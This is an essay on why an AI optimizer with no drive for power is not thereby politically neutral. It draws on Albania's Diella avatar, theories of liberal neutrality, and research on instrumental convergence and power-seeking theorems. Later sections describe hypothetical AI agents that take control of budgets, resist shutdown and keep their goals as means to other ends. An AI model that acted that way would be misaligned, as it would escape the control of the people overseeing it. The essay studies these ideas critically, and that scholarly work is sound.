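# Why indifference to power does not make an optimizer politically neutral

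## The idea that a ruler without ambition would be impartial

Political neutrality means, roughly, that those who hold authority do not favor some citizens or political views over others. People often argue that artificial intelligence could provide it. According to this argument, human rulers favor themselves and their friends because they want power, money or another term in office, so an AI system that wanted none of these would have no reason to favor anyone. The argument is much older than computers, and philosophers, economists and AI researchers have each worked on parts of it. In 2025 a government adopted it, at least in a speech.

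### Albania's virtual minister

On September 11, 2025, Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented a cabinet that included an AI avatar called Diella. It had started earlier that year as a chatbot on the government's online services portal, and as a "minister" it was to oversee public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Rama promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible", as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported. A week later, the government played parliament a three-minute address by the avatar, which included the claim that Diella had "no personal ambition or interests" (Semini, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, 2025). Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes.

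The line might appeal to Albanians. One in four users of public services there admitted to paying a bribe in the previous twelve months, according to the European Union's security think tank, EUISS (2025). The think tank described Diella as an attempt to curb corruption through "algorithmic rigor and supposed impartiality".

More than a year later, there is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tender. The president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella as a minister, because the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and it made Rama responsible for the avatar's "establishment and functioning". In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) found that Diella was still a chatbot. That November, Rama said in Paris that he was aiming for procurement done entirely with AI (24 ore, *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim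 loje*, 2026). On November 17 he presented a new model of centralized purchasing and a second AI assistant called Gjoni (Albeu.com, *Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni”*, 2026). The official account of that event, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026), is more cautious than his Paris remark. It describes a system in which AI supports every stage of the process and humans make the decisions. Work on the system was about to start, and Diella was still "being prepared" for a role that would include supervising the evaluation of bids. The economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement is the autumn of next year (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, 2026).

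Prosecutors have been investigating the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which developed Diella. In December 2025, Shehu reported, Albania's special anti-corruption court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior AKSHI officials. Prosecutors have examined 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about 59 million euros, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They allege that the winners were fixed in advance and that competitors faced threats and violence. The suspect tenders did not include the one for Diella's own development, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In July and August 2026, police in France and Albania arrested the two businessmen whom prosecutors place at the center of the scheme. Prosecutors had charged AKSHI's director and deputy director,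 but by mid-August they had indicted none of the accused, IntelliNews reported. By November 10 the investigation had extended to a former head of the state intelligence service and was still open, according to Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026).

None of this tests whether a system without ambition would award contracts fairly, because there are no awards to examine. The investigation does not count against the avatar either, since the suspects are people with ordinary human motives. But it does expose a gap in the speech, because the line about ambition covered the software but not the prime minister who answers for it or the staff who maintain it.

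### Reluctant philosophers and unambitious machines

The thought behind the speech goes back at least to Plato. In the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates argues that a city is best governed, and freest from civil strife, when its future rulers are the people least eager to rule. People who enter public life for private gain fight one another for office and ruin both themselves and the city. Plato would therefore have philosophers rule, since they know a better life than politics and take office only because they must. He also bars the guardians, the class from which the rulers come, from owning gold, silver or land and from having private families, so that no ruler has an estate to enlarge or a son to promote.

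Plato did not think reluctance alone qualified someone to rule. His rulers also spend decades studying mathematics and philosophy, and they take charge at about fifty, once they have grasped the Form of the Good, the standard by which anything else is worth having. They govern by that standard, censoring poets, sorting children into classes, and giving no say to citizens with a different view of the good life. So the classic text on unambitious rulers describes a government that is very far from neutral between ways of life. Plato would not have seen this as a defect, because he wanted rulers who were right, and he wanted them to lack ambition so that they would not be distracted.

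The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied this idea to machines in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argue that people fear intelligent machines will try to take over the world because intelligence and dominance went together in our own evolutionary history. Among often violent primates, a clever animal could rise in the group and leave more offspring. But intelligence is only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and it does not supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no such instinct unless somebody builds it in. Zador and LeCun point to orangutans and elephants, clever animals whose males fight over mates but whose females do not seek dominance, and suggest that the drive to dominate has more to do with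 testosterone than with intellect.

This is a plausible account of where a *drive* for power comes from, but it leaves open whether power might still be useful to a system without that drive. It is also not an argument for impartial government, and Zador and LeCun do not offer it as one. Their own premise fits poorly with using it that way. If intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", it can serve the goals of a party or a landlords' association as readily as those of the public, and they expect people to turn AI into weapons. Getting from their essay to Diella's speech requires a further inference, which people seldom state.

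### The inference and what is right in it

Spelled out, it has three steps:

1. Rulers are partial because they want power or private gain.
2. This system wants neither power nor private gain.
3. Therefore this system will be impartial.

If the first step means that ambition is one cause of partiality among several, the conclusion does not follow, because a ruler without ambition could still be partial for other reasons. The argument works only if ambition is the sole cause, or nearly so. Maximilien Robespierre is one awkward case for that claim. His admirers called him the Incorruptible because he took no bribes and lived modestly, yet few rulers of France have taken sides more fiercely.

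Still, the first step draws on serious economics. Public choice, a school that developed in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s around James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, studies politicians, officials and voters as people who pursue their own interests, much as buyers and sellers do. Earlier economists had often written policy advice as if for a benevolent despot, a ruler who would do whatever served the general welfare. Buchanan, following the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, objected that no such ruler exists. Anthony Downs, in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), modeled parties as teams that adopt policies in order to win office. William Niskanen argued in 1971 that the heads of government bureaus press for bigger budgets because salary, prestige and patronage tend to grow with them. In 1967, Tullock counted the cost of competition for government favors. When a government has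 a monopoly or a tariff to grant, firms spend money trying to win it, and the public gets nothing for that spending.

When a health minister has promised shorter hospital waiting times, public choice theory predicts that the new clinic will go to a district the governing party might lose, that the building contract may go to a donor, that a relative may end up on the hospital board, and that the minister will resist any reform that shrinks the ministry. Each of these distortions requires someone who stands to gain. Software has no seat to defend, no relatives, and no use for a bribe. If its only objective is to shorten waits, it would gain nothing from any of these distortions. The idea that a ruler without ambition would be impartial is right about these failures, which are a large part of what citizens complain about when they call a government unfair.

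The gain is limited, as the same economists would notice, because a bidder who cannot bribe the software can still bribe the person who feeds it data or the official who may overrule it. Public choice writers generally trust rules that bind whoever holds office and are skeptical of plans that depend on finding better rulers. Albania has some experience with rules, too. In the speech that the Media and Information Agency published, Rama said that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31 percent of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. If his figures are right, that fall happened before Diella was anything more than a chatbot.

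A machine without ambition revives the idea of the benevolent despot, which Buchanan thought he had discredited, as something people might build. But even a despot with good motives needed somebody to tell him what the general welfare was.

### What it means for a machine to want power

The second step of the inference is about what a system "wants", a word that for machines is usually defined using decision theory. An *optimizer* is a system that picks, among the options it sees, the one that scores highest on some *objective*. The objective, also called a utility function, is a ranking or score over outcomes. An optimizer wants something if its objective gives a higher score to outcomes that contain it. The machine administrator that people hope for fits this definition well, because it would take a public goal and pursue it without distraction, while a chatbot that helps people find the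 right form fits only loosely.

Suppose a health ministry tells such a system to cut hospital waiting times, and scores it on the average number of days between referral and treatment. Short waits are then its *final goal*, the thing it pursues for its own sake. To shorten waits, it will also pursue more hours in the operating theaters, better records of who is waiting, and enough nurses at weekends. These are *instrumental goals*, which it pursues because they help it reach another goal. If extra theater hours stopped shortening waits, the system would stop pursuing them.

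Power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, can be a goal of either kind, so indifference to power has two meanings, which the inference confuses. A system is *indifferent to power as an end* when its objective gives no value to power itself. The hospital system easily meets this condition because it gives the same score to any two outcomes with the same average wait, whoever controls the budget. A system is *indifferent to power as a means* when it never prefers an option because it would gain more power from it. This condition is much stronger, and the hospital system may well fail it.

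Give it two plans, with invented numbers. Under plan A it rearranges the operating lists within its present authority, and the average wait falls to 60 days. Under plan B it first obtains control over the budgets of family doctors and nursing homes, moves some of their money into surgery, and brings the wait down to 50 days. The score of a plan *p* is

U(p) = −E[W | p]

where W is the average wait in days and E[W | p] is the wait to expect if the system follows plan *p*. Plan A scores −60 and plan B scores −50, so the optimizer picks B. Now add a term for ambition:

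U(p) = −E[W | p] + λ · E[C | p]

Here C measures how much the system controls, and λ (lambda) is the weight its objective puts on control for its own sake. Indifference to power as an end means that λ is zero. In the example, λ was zero from the start, and the system still sought control of the budgets because that control lowers W. To be indifferent to power as a means, the system would have to disregard the ten days that plan B gains through its new authority, and an instruction to cut waiting times doesn't require this.

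The line in Diella's speech is a statement about λ. So is Zador and LeCun's point about dominance.

### Where the inference can fail

Step 2 is therefore one weak point, because it can be true of an agent's ends without being true of its means. Researchers call the general form of this worry *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources.

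The argument's other weak points are between steps 2 and 3, and they would remain even if the system chose plan A every time. The system's objective may already favor one side of a political dispute. An average counts a day's wait for a new hip the same as a day's wait for a cancer operation, and it leaves out nursing homes. Someone at the ministry made those choices, and voters might have chosen differently. Telling the system to serve citizens' preferences instead might not solve this, because citizens disagree and the method used to combine their preferences can also favor some of them. For example, counting everyone equally may put different patients first than weighting by medical need.

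Finally, the effects may be unequal even if nobody intended them to be. Perhaps the shortest average wait comes from moving all surgery to the capital, which leaves mountain villages a day's drive from an operating theater. A system can have effects like these without making the final decision. EUISS pointed out that Diella would "sort, prioritise, and frame" the information officials use to decide, even if a human signed every contract. Whether the villagers could fairly call the hospital system biased depends on what they mean by neutrality, since a policy can be neutral in its aim and still have unequal results.

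## What political neutrality can mean

If the hospital system moves all surgery to the capital, the health minister can defend the policy's purpose while the mountain villagers complain about its results. Political philosophers have had much the same argument since the 1970s. They ask whether a state should be neutral between *conceptions of the good*, or people's ideas of how to live, including religions, cultures and tastes in art or sport. To answer, they have had to say which part of a policy needs to be neutral.

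### Four kinds of neutrality

In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Alan Patten divides policymaking into the state's intentions, the policy it adopts, and the policy's expected effects. "Intentions" can mean what a policy is for or why the state adopts it, so this division gives four kinds of neutrality.

| Kind of neutrality | Part of the scheme | The state breaches it when | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
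| Aim | I | it adopts a policy in order to make one way of life more or less successful | A ministry closes village clinics so that people will give up mountain life |
| Justification | I | its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgment about the value of a way of life | A ministry treats sports injuries first because it thinks athletes lead better lives |
| Effects | E | its policies leave one way of life better or worse off than its rivals, relative to a baseline | Surgery moves to the capital, and mountain life becomes harder |
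| Treatment | P | its policies give one way of life more help or hindrance than its rivals | Hospitals pay for Christian chaplains and no others |

Neutrality of treatment is Patten's own proposal, and the other kinds were already familiar. All four apply to political views as well as to ways of life. (Voting theorists also use the word "neutrality", for procedures that treat every option alike.)

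Aim and justification usually go together, but not always. A government might subsidize mountain villages because it wants people living near the border. It then aims to help village life without judging it better than city life.

### Patten's dilemma

A policy can be neutral in both aim and justification and still clearly favor one religion over others. Patten imagines legislators who establish a church purely for its social benefits. They have no opinion on whether the religion is true. They think that many citizens will respect the state more if it associates itself with the majority's faith, and that this will help the state pursue its other objectives. The policy is neutral in aim because the legislators want a more effective state, and neutral in justification because their reason for wanting one doesn't depend on the merits of any religion.

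Neutrality of effects handles the church case better, since official backing will probably help the established religion at the expense of the others and so is not neutral. But by this standard, almost no other policy is neutral either. Patten, adapting an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, measures the success of a way of life by how many people follow it or by how easy it is to follow. By these measures, freedom of speech and religion have unequal effects, because boring or unpopular ways of life do worse when people are free to leave them. A fair distribution of income makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Few liberals think the state owes anyone compensation for these effects, so Patten concludes that liberals do not accept a general duty to be neutral in effects.

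Neutrality is hard to define because a test based on intentions can count an established church as neutral, while a test based on effects rules out almost everything, including the basic liberties.

Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, argues that both halves of the dilemma are weaker than they look. The church case may show only that neutral reasons are not enough, and a state could still be required to have them. The liberties have unequal effects compared with a system that locks people into their present way of life, but that system need not be the baseline. A policy's effects are always relative to an alternative, and every policy has unequal effects relative to *some* alternative.

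### Measuring help without measuring results

Patten responds to the dilemma by asking whether the policy itself gives rival ways of life equivalent help. But something counts as help only because it tends to produce good results, so comparing two kinds of help may require comparing their results. Neutrality of treatment would then be no different from neutrality of effects.

He answers with the example of a philanthropist who must divide money between two worthy projects. Suppose she has $100,000, and one project needs three times as much as the other to do equally well (the numbers are invented). To get equal results, she must give $75,000 to the needier project and $25,000 to the other, but to help them equally she must give each $50,000. Money counts as help because of what it can achieve, but she can give equal amounts without knowing how either project will turn out.

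Taxes work the same way. Patten imagines a tax of 15 percent on the goods used in one way of life and 25 percent on the goods used in its rival. The government treats the people who pay the higher rate worse, even if it has no wish to promote either way of life, has no view on which is better, and causes no one to switch.

Patten's example of equal treatment with unequal results is a public field. A local authority that used to ban team sports there now lets any group sign up to play whatever it likes. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket. The softball players get their games, but the new policy does little for the cricketers, who can't raise two teams. Patten thinks most people would agree that the authority has not taken sides, because it gave both groups the same rights.

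These cases are easy because dollars, tax rates and permits come in units that anyone can compare. A state can sometimes avoid the comparison by staying out of the matter, as when it separates church and state, or by providing something nearly everybody uses, such as a fire service that protects synagogues along with every other building. But Patten also allows a state to help each group in its own way. A town that builds a skateboard park might owe its swimmers a pool, and it would then have to decide how large a pool is equivalent to the park. Equal spending might buy the swimmers very little, since pools are expensive. If the town instead compares how much each group would benefit, it is measuring results again.

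Lister presses this point by varying the philanthropist example. The philanthropist now gives the same amount to two elementary schools for extracurricular activities, but one is in a rich neighborhood that could easily have raised the money itself. Many people would deny that the schools were treated equally, and we need a theory of justice to say whether they are right. Lister also notes that Patten's later definition includes the phrase "relative to an appropriate baseline". Neutrality of treatment may therefore be just a special case of neutrality of effects, one that counts only direct effects and compares them with the right alternative.

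Replying in *Equal Recognition*, Patten (2015) largely accepted that neutrality of treatment could be one version of neutrality of effects, and said the remaining difference might be only terminological. If so, he argued, it is the version that escapes the usual objections, and it deserves its own name. He added that his principle requires equal treatment of conceptions of the good, while Lister had written about equal treatment of persons.

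Another objection concerns people who want none of the things on offer. De Vries (2020), in *Against hands-on neutrality*, considers a town that has built football fields and then, to be fair, pays for basketball and tennis courts. Residents who dislike all sports must help fund the courts but get nothing from them. De Vries argues that this fails to respect these residents as moral equals, and that atheists could make the same complaint about subsidies that spread religious benefits more evenly. The town could extend the compensation to other interests, such as music or chess, but then somebody has to decide which interests count as rivals.

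People can sometimes measure help without measuring results, and neutrality of treatment is then a usable standard. A tax office can get a good deal of guidance from it, but a town council gets much less, because the council must first choose the groups, the unit of help and the baseline, and those choices can themselves favor somebody.

### The existing distribution as a baseline

The most tempting baseline is the current situation. In another invented example, villagers wait 80 days for surgery and people in the capital wait 60, and a new plan would cut this to 70 and 50. Compared with today, both groups would wait ten days less, so the plan looks neutral. Compared with a rival plan under which everybody would wait 60 days, villagers would wait ten days longer and people in the capital ten days less. The plan's figures are the same in both comparisons, so the different result comes from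 the choice of baseline.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Partial Constitution* (1993) that American courts had often taken existing property, income, legal entitlements and even preferences as their baseline without defending that choice. He called this "status quo neutrality". Under it, "respect for the status quo signals neutrality" (quoted in Bennett, *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, 1994), and any departure looks partisan.

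His main example is the minimum wage. According to a Boston Review essay that sets out the argument, opponents of minimum wage and maximum hours laws used the Constitution to block them from about 1905 to 1935. They held that government must be neutral between employers and employees, and that such laws took from one to give to the other. Supporters of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal replied that wages had never been free of government. An employer's bargaining position depends on property, contract and tort law, which the state makes and enforces. A court that protects the existing wage is therefore acting, as is a legislature that raises it, and both need to give reasons for what they do.

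In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, David Bernstein challenged Sunstein's earlier account of the judges of that period, including the claim that they regarded the common law as part of nature. In his reply, *Lochnering* (2003), Sunstein granted that he had not written legal history but still saw a close connection between the court's decisions and its use of common-law baselines. The point about baselines holds even if Bernstein is right about the judges, because it concerns what property law does rather than what the judges believed about it.

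Bennett's more damaging complaint is that Sunstein wants public reasons to decide the baseline but never specifies what counts as a good enough reason. Sunstein also defends existing property holdings at some length, arguing that people plan around them and that they protect citizens from arbitrary state action. This suggests a modest reading of his argument, in which the status quo may well be the right baseline in a particular case, but whoever chooses it has made a political choice and ought to defend it.

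Imagining a state that does nothing does not help either. Lister cites an example from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that a law against rape affects men and women differently compared with a world without such a law. That does not make the law unfair to men, because the law has its own justification and a world without it is the wrong comparison. Designers of AI systems face the same problem when they try to limit how much a system changes the world, since they must first specify what the world would have been like without the system's influence.

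### Neutral for reasons that are not neutral

A common objection to neutrality is that it refutes itself, because any argument for it has to appeal to some value, such as freedom or peace, that some people reject. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made an early objection of this kind to John Rawls, who derived his principles of justice from an imagined choice by people who do not know their place in society or their idea of a good life. Nagel thought that this supposedly fair starting point already assumed a liberal, individualistic view of what people want.

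Patten answers by distinguishing two positions neutrality can have among our values. It can be "upstream", a master principle that every other justification must satisfy, in which case Nagel's kind of objection is serious. Or it can be "downstream", a policy people adopt because of other values, which need not be neutral. In Patten's example, the United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. It would still be neutral between Denmark and Norway, even though its motive is partial to Sweden.

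His own theory derives neutrality from a value he calls a fair opportunity for self-determination. By this he means a fair chance for people to pursue the way of life they hold. He admits that this is a particular liberal value, which is consistent with his theory because he promised only equal treatment of certain rivals for a stated reason, not a standpoint above all values. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* argues similarly that a neutral state rests on a substantive moral good, the relations between people who disagree. It compares the state to a marriage therapist, who may privately side with one spouse but does her job by not taking sides.

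Escaping the contradiction leaves Patten with a limited neutrality. It does not extend to ways of life that deny self-determination to other people, and other weighty values can override it even where it applies. Patten also has no automatic answer to someone who starts from a different value. Lister imagines an opponent who wants everyone to have a fair opportunity to *flourish*, as the opponent understands flourishing, and who measures equal treatment by that standard. Patten replies that this would be unfair to people who don't share that understanding. If meaningful work is part of flourishing, for instance, those who would rather have leisure may end up with fewer resources for the life they want. This may be a good argument, but it is about which value is right, and neutrality can't settle that.

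Neutrality can also be a matter of degree, though people who say that "nothing is neutral" tend to assume it is all or nothing. Raz held that it admits of degrees in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), even though he opposed the doctrine of state neutrality. Tax rates of 15 and 16 percent are closer to neutral treatment than rates of 15 and 25. A country cannot run its courts in every language its residents speak, but it can hire interpreters. It makes sense to ask a government to be more neutral even when perfect neutrality may be out of reach.

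However, moving closer to neutrality on one measure can mean moving further from it on another. If the local authority paid for extra cricket coaching, the two sports' results would become more equal, but their treatment would become less equal. "More neutral" has a definite meaning only once people have agreed on the kind of neutrality and the baseline.

### Neutrality and impartiality

People often use "neutral" and "impartial" as synonyms, but the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement lists them as separate principles. Impartiality is about how aid workers treat individuals. Marshall Red Cross' *7 Fundamental Principles* rules out discrimination by nationality, race, religious belief, class or political opinion. Aid workers must help people according to need alone, starting with the most urgent cases. Neutrality concerns the parties to a conflict. The movement may not take sides in hostilities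 or engage in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies, so that it can "continue to enjoy the confidence of all", as ICRC's *Our Fundamental Principles* puts it.

An organization can adopt neutrality for reasons that are not neutral. Nils Melzer, who directs law and policy at the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in *Interview with Nils Melzer* that the organization's neutrality is "not an expression of moral indifference" about the cause of a conflict. The organization stays neutral because it cares about the wounded and needs to work as an intermediary.

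The two principles can require different things. If a field hospital has ten beds, and the ten most urgent cases are nine soldiers from one army and one from the other, an impartial surgeon admits those ten. A surgeon who gave each army five beds would treat the armies equally, but would turn away four men in greater need than the four admitted in their place. The impartial surgeon is also neutral in aim, since she isn't trying to help either side win, even though her work returns more soldiers to one army than to the other.

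Impartiality requires a standard. Most people accept urgent need as the standard for wartime surgery, but in politics citizens disagree about which standard to use. An official who ranks every patient by the same formula, regardless of who they are, may be applying it impartially. But if one party campaigned for that formula and another against it, the official is carrying out one party's program.

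### The unambitious optimizer

The hospital system's lack of ambition (λ = 0) rules out one non-neutral aim, favoring itself for its own sake. Every aim that favors some citizens over others remains possible, as one more term in the objective makes clear:

U(p) = −E[W | p] + λ · E[C | p] + μ · E[M | p]

M is the number of people who live in mountain villages, and μ (mu) is the weight the objective puts on that number. If μ is positive, the system will try to keep the villages populated, and if μ is negative, it will try to empty them. Setting λ, the weight on how much the system controls, to zero doesn't change μ, so a system could be indifferent to power and still pursue a partisan program.

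Even with μ at zero, the system might adopt a non-neutral aim as a means to its objective. If average waits fall when villagers move closer to the hospitals, making village life less attractive would serve that objective, even though the objective gives no value to that result in itself.

Neutrality of justification depends on why people chose the objective. The ministry may have picked average waiting time because the figure was easy to collect, or because an official thought city people deserved better care. The system would behave the same way in both cases, so the villagers cannot infer the reason from its indifference to power.

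Whether the system seeks power has even less to do with its effects, since the villagers' drive to the capital would be just as long either way.

Equal treatment can conflict with optimizing. An optimizer in charge of Patten's public field, scored on the number of people who play each week, would give every slot to softball, because an hour set aside for a handful of cricketers lowers the score. The human authority let anyone sign up. For the optimizer to do the same, somebody would first have to decide that cricketers should have a turn even when fewer people get to play, and then write equal access into its objective or impose it as a rule.

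## How goals unrelated to power can still lead to seeking it

In the hospital example, the system took control of the budgets of family doctors and nursing homes even though its objective placed no value on control. One example with convenient numbers doesn't show how common such cases are. Some researchers have argued that nearly any goal would push a capable system toward seeking control. Others reply that these arguments support a much weaker claim than people usually draw from them.

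### Useful to have and worth pursuing

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argued that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm, because almost any goal gives it reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and stop people from changing the goal. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". They come from reasoning about means and ends, unlike the instincts Zador and LeCun had in mind. Omohundro's shortest version of the argument, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), is that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stop people from turning it off, because it would then play no chess.

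The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), gave the argument its usual form and the name "instrumental convergence". He paired it with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His list of convergent means included surviving, keeping one's goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Later writers added power, which arguably covers most of the list.

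Bostrom argues that having certain things, such as resources, would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, for many goals and in many situations, and concludes that many agents will probably pursue them. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, both object that this conclusion doesn't follow. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him with his own ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might well fail. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources first, since that would delay the milk.

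The hospital system is in the same position. Controlling the family doctors' budgets would cut waiting times by ten days, but if getting control took two years of litigation and slowed surgery in the meantime, the system might do better to leave the budgets alone. An agent may therefore not seek power even when having it would help, and most of the formal work is about whether agents will seek it.

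### Nine end states against one

A toy model shows why people expect agents with unknown goals to seek power. A machine can keep operating or shut down. If it keeps operating, it can steer itself into any one of nine end states, and if it shuts down, it ends in a tenth. Nobody knows its goals, so we represent them by giving each end state a random score, drawn independently from the same distribution. Each of the ten states is equally likely to score highest, so the machine has a nine in ten chance of preferring a state it can reach only by operating, even though it places no value on operating itself.

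This result depends on the machine being able to choose among the nine outcomes. If operating led to one of them at random, the machine would compare their average score with the score for shutting down. If the scores were distributed symmetrically around a middle value, the machine would then be equally likely to favor operating or shutting down.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into theorems, and most later theorems on the subject build on the version they published in 2021. They use a standard model from machine learning, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and a *reward function* gives each state a number. A *policy* tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Their definition of power is narrower than the everyday one, because it measures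 how well an agent could do, on average, at a range of goals:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R is a reward function, and D is a probability distribution over reward functions, which can represent our uncertainty about the agent's goals. The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts for γ times as much. V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an agent would collect by starting in s and acting optimally for R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over reward functions from D. The total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the fraction in front turns it into an average per step.

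In the toy model, suppose the scores are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, the average value of a single score. The state from which the machine can choose among nine end states has a power of 9/10, the average value of the highest of nine scores.

The first main result is about keeping options open. Suppose that an agent in state s can take action a or action a′, and that the futures open to it after a include a copy of those open after a′, so that the two match once some pairs of states have traded names. Suppose also that it can reach these futures only through those two actions. Then

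P_D(s, a, γ) ≥_most P_D(s, a′, γ)

where P_D(s, a, γ) is the probability that a is an optimal action in s when the reward function comes from D. The sign ≥_most refers to a count. Take D and shuffle, in every possible way, which states get which rewards. At least as many of the shuffled versions favor a as favor a′. Under similar conditions, a also tends to lead to states with more POWER. In the toy model, take a reward function that gives 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to everything else. Shuffling can put that 1 in ten places, and nine of them are behind "keep operating".

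The second result concerns agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, which corresponds to γ = 1:

P_D(A, average) ≥_most P_D(B, average)

A and B are sets of ways in which the agent could spend the long run, such as staying in one state or going around a cycle. P_D(A, average) is the probability that some long-run pattern in A is optimal. The result holds when A contains a copy of B and neither shares any states with the agent's other long-run possibilities. It follows that such agents tend not to end up in any particular state. An agent that enters a shutdown state can't leave it, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If we keep the game's rules but replace its score with other reward functions, under most of them it is still best to avoid the ghosts, because a living player can reach thousands of situations and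 a dead one can reach only the "game over" screen.

These theorems cover agents that act optimally in finite worlds they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They add that we generally know something about a system's goal, because designers usually try to specify a good one.

### Power as a set of lotteries

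Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses weaker assumptions. He places the agent at a point in a decision tree with finitely many final outcomes. Each plan available from that point gives a *lottery*, a probability for each outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the scores it gives to possible outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no region of possible goals. He leaves aside constant utility functions, which score every outcome the same, because a system with one would have no goals. A kind of power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful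 position as the less powerful one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses that position with probability 1.

| Kind of power | Position A gives more power than position B when | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides | Strict |
| Interiority | all of B's lotteries lie inside A's range, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
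| Permuted inclusion | A would include B's lotteries, and others besides, if some outcomes traded names | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | B's lotteries would lie inside A's range, with room to spare, if some outcomes traded names | Strict |

With inclusion, the agent loses nothing by choosing A and may gain. Survival is a rough example, because an agent that survives can usually produce the same outcome as its destruction would have by doing nothing. With interiority, the agent always gains, because whatever it wants, it can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Money, energy and computing power come close to this when they help with every goal. An agent will even accept a small enough risk of an outcome it dislikes to gain this kind of power.

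Permuted inclusion compares how much an agent can do regardless of which outcomes it can affect, and this weakens the result. In Tarsney's counterexample, position B offers a single lottery that gives outcomes x, y and z probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Position A offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping x and y turns B's lottery into one of A's, so A gives more power in this sense. But an agent that prefers x to y will choose B, and one that prefers y to x will choose A. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it is equally likely to choose either position.

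Tarsney proves that no single scale of power that ranks every position can predict what random agents will choose. With ten possible outcomes, one position might let an agent veto any one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. Another might let it boost any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, expects a score of 1 from the veto and 11/12 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, expects 1/9 from the veto and 1/4 from the boost. So we need to know something about such agents' goals to say which position they would prefer. Similarly, a political party that mainly wants to stop one bill values a blocking minority, while a party with its own program wants the power to pass laws.

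Real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so inclusion and interiority seldom apply exactly, and the general result may predict little about everyday decisions. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of *absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in the score an agent can expect. Most agents with a good chance of such power would be tempted to seek it, unless they already expected to do very well without it or getting it required very large sacrifices. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little about how agents will behave in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking power is risky.

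### What random goals do and do not favor

Gallow also gives his imaginary superintelligence, Sia, random desires. He scores every possible course of the world independently, with the same average for each and a symmetric spread around that average. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, even if one involves seizing a power station and the other involves gardening. When Sia makes a one-off choice among *n* options, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, or a quarter when there are three options.

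Random desires favor some choices over others. Gallow finds three such biases, including one toward plans that leave less to chance. The score of a plan with many possible outcomes is an average of many random scores, so it tends to fall near the middle and is seldom the best. This bias does not obviously favor power. A machine's choices after it makes itself smarter are uncertain, so self-improvement may leave more to chance than staying as it is.

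A machine is also biased toward keeping its present desires, at least in simple cases, because with new desires it may later choose something that its present desires rank lower. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

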